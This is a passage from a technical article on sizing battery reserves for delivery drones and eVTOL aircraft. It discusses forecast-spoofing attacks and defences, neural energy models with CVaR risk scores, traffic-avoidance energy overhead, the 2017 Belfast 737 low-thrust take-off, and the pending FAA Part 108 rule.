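An attacker might respond by keeping the forecast correct at first and falsifying only the wind near the destination. If the headwind really is 4 m/s at first, the drone can fly 86 km and still get home if it uses its reserve. If the forecast becomes false only at that point, 29 km remain, and the error would have to be 8 m/s instead of 3.2 m/s to empty the battery before the drone arrives. An attacker who waits until the drone can no longer turn back therefore needs a much larger error, which is easier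 to notice.

Monitoring also means the reserve only has to cover the energy lost before the drone detects the error and the energy needed to reach a safe landing site, instead of the error over the whole flight. With the 15 Wh gauge error, the drone loses about 15 Wh before detection. If a landing site is never more than 10 km away, reaching it takes about 46 Wh, even flying straight into the 8 m/s wind. The 100 Wh reserve is enough for both.

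Diverting works only if the battery reading is genuine and there is somewhere to land. Over open water or a dense city, there may be no landing site within 10 km. The attacker still benefits from a safe diversion, because the drone has not made its delivery.

### Reserves based on simulated flights

A fixed 20% reserve is the same on calm and gusty days. Choudhry and colleagues instead estimate each flight's risk from how widely its energy use could vary.

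Their energy model is a temporal convolutional network, which slides small filters along a time series and uses only present and past values. Each layer combines values spaced further apart than the layer before, so a few layers can cover a long stretch of flight. They trained it on 114 real flights of a small quadcopter, totalling about four hours. On test flights, its average error in power was 9.1%, compared with 12.7% for an analytical method. A version with only 5,225 parameters, small enough for a modest on-board computer, was almost as accurate.

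To assess a planned flight, they simulate it many times with different winds and added turbulence, and use the network to calculate the energy for each run. They then convert each energy e into a risk score:

G = exp(γ / max(C − e, λ)) − 1

Here C is the usable battery capacity, and γ and λ are constants that the operator chooses. The score rises steeply as the remaining energy C − e shrinks, until that energy falls to λ. The final measure is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), here the average score of the worst 5% of runs. CVaR reflects how bad those runs are, unlike the 95th percentile, which is only the score at which the worst 5% begins.

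In one example, Choudhry and colleagues simulated a flight among about ten buildings 1,000 times, with wind speeds averaging 3.1 m/s (standard deviation 1.55 m/s). The runs used an average of 35 kJ of a 369 kJ battery, and the conditional value at risk (CVaR) was 0.212. A run that used exactly the average energy would have a value of 0.211, so bad winds hardly mattered on such a short flight.

With the constants in that example, the score reaches its maximum of 1 when the battery falls to a quarter of its charge, so a flight that lands with 20% left scores the same as one that runs out in the air. An operator who wants to tell them apart would have to choose a lower λ.

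Traffic is another reason to keep energy in reserve. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *eVTOL Aircraft Energy Overhead Estimation under Conflict Resolution in High-Density Airspaces*, calculated how much extra energy an electric vertical take-off and landing (eVTOL) aircraft uses to stay clear of others. Companies are developing these aircraft mainly as air taxis. The calculation was based on nearly 72,000 simulated crossings of a circular area 20 nautical miles wide. Each simulation started with between 10 and 60 aircraft in the area, and an algorithm made small changes to their speed and heading when two were about to come too close.

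The median energy overhead, compared with a clear run, was below 1.5% at every traffic level. In the busiest traffic, 95% of crossings had an overhead of no more than 5.3%, but the worst had an overhead of 44%.

Zongo and Wei also trained a neural network to predict the overhead at the start of each crossing. The overhead depends on encounters that haven't happened yet, and the network explained only about 22% of its variance. The network also gives a range for each prediction, which is more useful for setting a reserve. Ranges meant to contain 90% of the outcomes contained 98%, so they are conservative. With these ranges, an operator could hold back about 3% in quiet traffic and 7% in a crowded sector, instead of 5% everywhere.

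These percentages may be too low for a complete flight. The simulations cover only cruise, and Zongo and Wei expect conflicts near take-off and landing sites to increase energy use more. They also divide each aircraft's energy by the length of its path, which leaves out the extra distance of a detour if they mean the path actually flown. Their power model has not been compared with flight tests, although errors in it should partly cancel because the overhead is a ratio.

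### Why calibrated bounds can fail under attack

A 90% bound is calibrated if it holds in about 90% of cases like those used to test it. An attacker can look for the cases where it fails, as with the probability guarantee for braking distance. An attacker can also shift the bound, because the software calculates both the bound and the prediction from the same false inputs.

Suppose the planner for the 115 km flight allows for ordinary forecast error by simulating headwinds around the reported 4 m/s, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. The worst 5% of those headwinds average about 6.1 m/s. The flight would need 460 Wh in that wind, which is within the battery's capacity, so the planner might approve it. With a correct report of 8 m/s, the same method would give 644 Wh and the planner would refuse the flight. The false report lowers the whole range of simulated headwinds, including the worst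 ones.

Zongo and Wei's network has no wind input, so a false wind cannot change its bound or be detected from it. Its inputs include the positions and movements of nearby aircraft, so an attacker who hid that traffic could presumably reduce a 7% reserve to 3%. For the drone in the example, that would remove about 16 Wh, which matters much less than a large error in the wind.

Small errors in several inputs are another problem. Suppose that on the 115 km flight:

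- the reported headwind is 0.8 m/s too low
- the drone is 6% heavier than its operator entered
- the model underestimates by 5%
- the battery holds 5% less than its gauge shows

Each of the first three errors adds about 5% to the energy the flight needs, and all four together bring it to 463 Wh. The battery holds 475 Wh, so the errors use 88 Wh of the 100 Wh reserve and leave 12 Wh. If the errors were random and independent, they would partly cancel and typically use about 43 Wh. The planner should instead add the errors for any inputs that one attacker can falsify together.

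One option is to widen the bounds to cover a stated input tolerance τ, for example by budgeting for the worst wind within τ of the reported wind. The operator keeps the ordinary reserve on top. A tolerance of 2 m/s would shorten this drone's longest approved flight from 115 to 101 km. With a true headwind of 8 m/s, the shorter flight needs 467 Wh and the drone lands with 33 Wh. A tolerance of 4 m/s would limit the flight to 86 km, a quarter less than the original 115 km. An over-estimating surrogate adds a separate margin for the model's own error.

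The other option is to re-plan in flight from measured energy use, which doesn't reduce range when the forecast is right. Zongo and Wei also suggest that updates during the flight could improve their predictions. An operator with good landing sites along the route can probably rely mostly on re-planning and keep the tolerance small. Without such sites, the tolerance has to cover most of the error, and the operator loses range on every flight.

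### A take-off with a false temperature

A false operating condition can reduce a margin designed for ordinary variation, as an accidental error on a crewed airliner showed. The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Report on the serious incident to Boeing 737-86J, C-FWGH* (2018) describes a Boeing 737 that left Belfast for Corfu on 21 July 2017 with far too little thrust because the crew had entered an outside air temperature of −52 °C into the flight management computer. The actual temperature was 16 °C. The aircraft lifted off at the very end of the runway and struck a light 29 m beyond it, but nobody was hurt.

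Flight Safety Australia says −52 °C was probably the forecast temperature at the top of the climb, entered in the wrong field. The engines were set to 81.5%, but the take-off required 93.3%. These figures are presumably fan speeds, because the AAIB gives the thrust as 60% of the maximum rating.

The computer calculated correctly. For a given thrust, the required fan speed is proportional to the square root of the absolute air temperature. Multiplying 93.3% by √(221/289), the ratio for −52 °C and 16 °C, gives 81.6%, almost exactly what the engines were set to. The wrong temperature input therefore accounts for the entire error.

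The AAIB found that the safety margins in take-off distance calculations allow for normal variation but become unreliable or ineffective after a data-entry error, because the error's effect can be very large. This is the best real-world evidence against relying on reserves alone. The aircraft involved avoided a worse collision because there were no obstacles beyond the runway and the ground was favourable.

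Both remedies for drones have counterparts here. A later version of the computer's software compared the entered temperature with the temperature the aircraft measured, and would have alerted the crew. The AAIB also tested a monitor that checks acceleration early in the take-off run. It would have given a warning while the aircraft was slow enough to stop well before the end of the runway. Like a check of energy per kilometre, the monitor works without identifying which input was wrong.

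The pilots didn't notice the slow acceleration until the end of the runway was close, which the AAIB attributes to normal limits of human performance. They applied full thrust about 4 km beyond the runway, and the aircraft then climbed normally. A drone running out of charge has no unused power to use.

Belfast was not a unique case. Flight Safety Australia compares it with an Emirates take-off from Melbourne in 2009, when someone had entered a weight 100 tonnes too low and the aircraft hit structures near the end of the runway. Its article *Investigator calls for take-off acceleration monitoring* reports that the AAIB listed 33 investigated cases.

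### Reserve rules in late 2026

Part 108, the main US rule for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's line of sight, is not yet final. The FAA published its proposal on 7 August 2025 and must by law issue the final version by 7 December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the government's regulatory office, OIRA, was still reviewing the text it had received on 10 July. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, noted when the text was sent that its substance was not yet public.

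Part 108 is still a proposal, so it sets no binding energy reserve yet. The US Department of Transportation describes it as performance-based, which usually means that a rule specifies a result and leaves operators some choice in how to achieve it. Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight* lists package delivery among the uses. For now, most commercial drones need an individual waiver to fly beyond visual line of sight, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, so the reserve may depend partly on the waiver's terms. Part 108 applies to unmanned aircraft, so it would not set the reserve for an eVTOL air taxi with a pilot on board.

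Under Europe's risk-based rules, a drone operator probably has to justify its reserve in its safety case and could include false weather data among the risks.

An operator can convert any reserve given in minutes into the wind error it covers. If the planned ground speed is G, the flight should take a time T, and the reserve lasts for a further time S, the reserve covers an error of

G · S / (T + S)

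At a planned ground speed of 16 m/s, a 30-minute reserve covers an error of 8 m/s on a half-hour flight but only 3.2 m/s on a two-hour flight. A 20-minute reserve covers 6.4 m/s on the half-hour flight and 2.3 m/s on the two-hour flight. These figures assume the drone holds its airspeed and nothing else uses the reserve.
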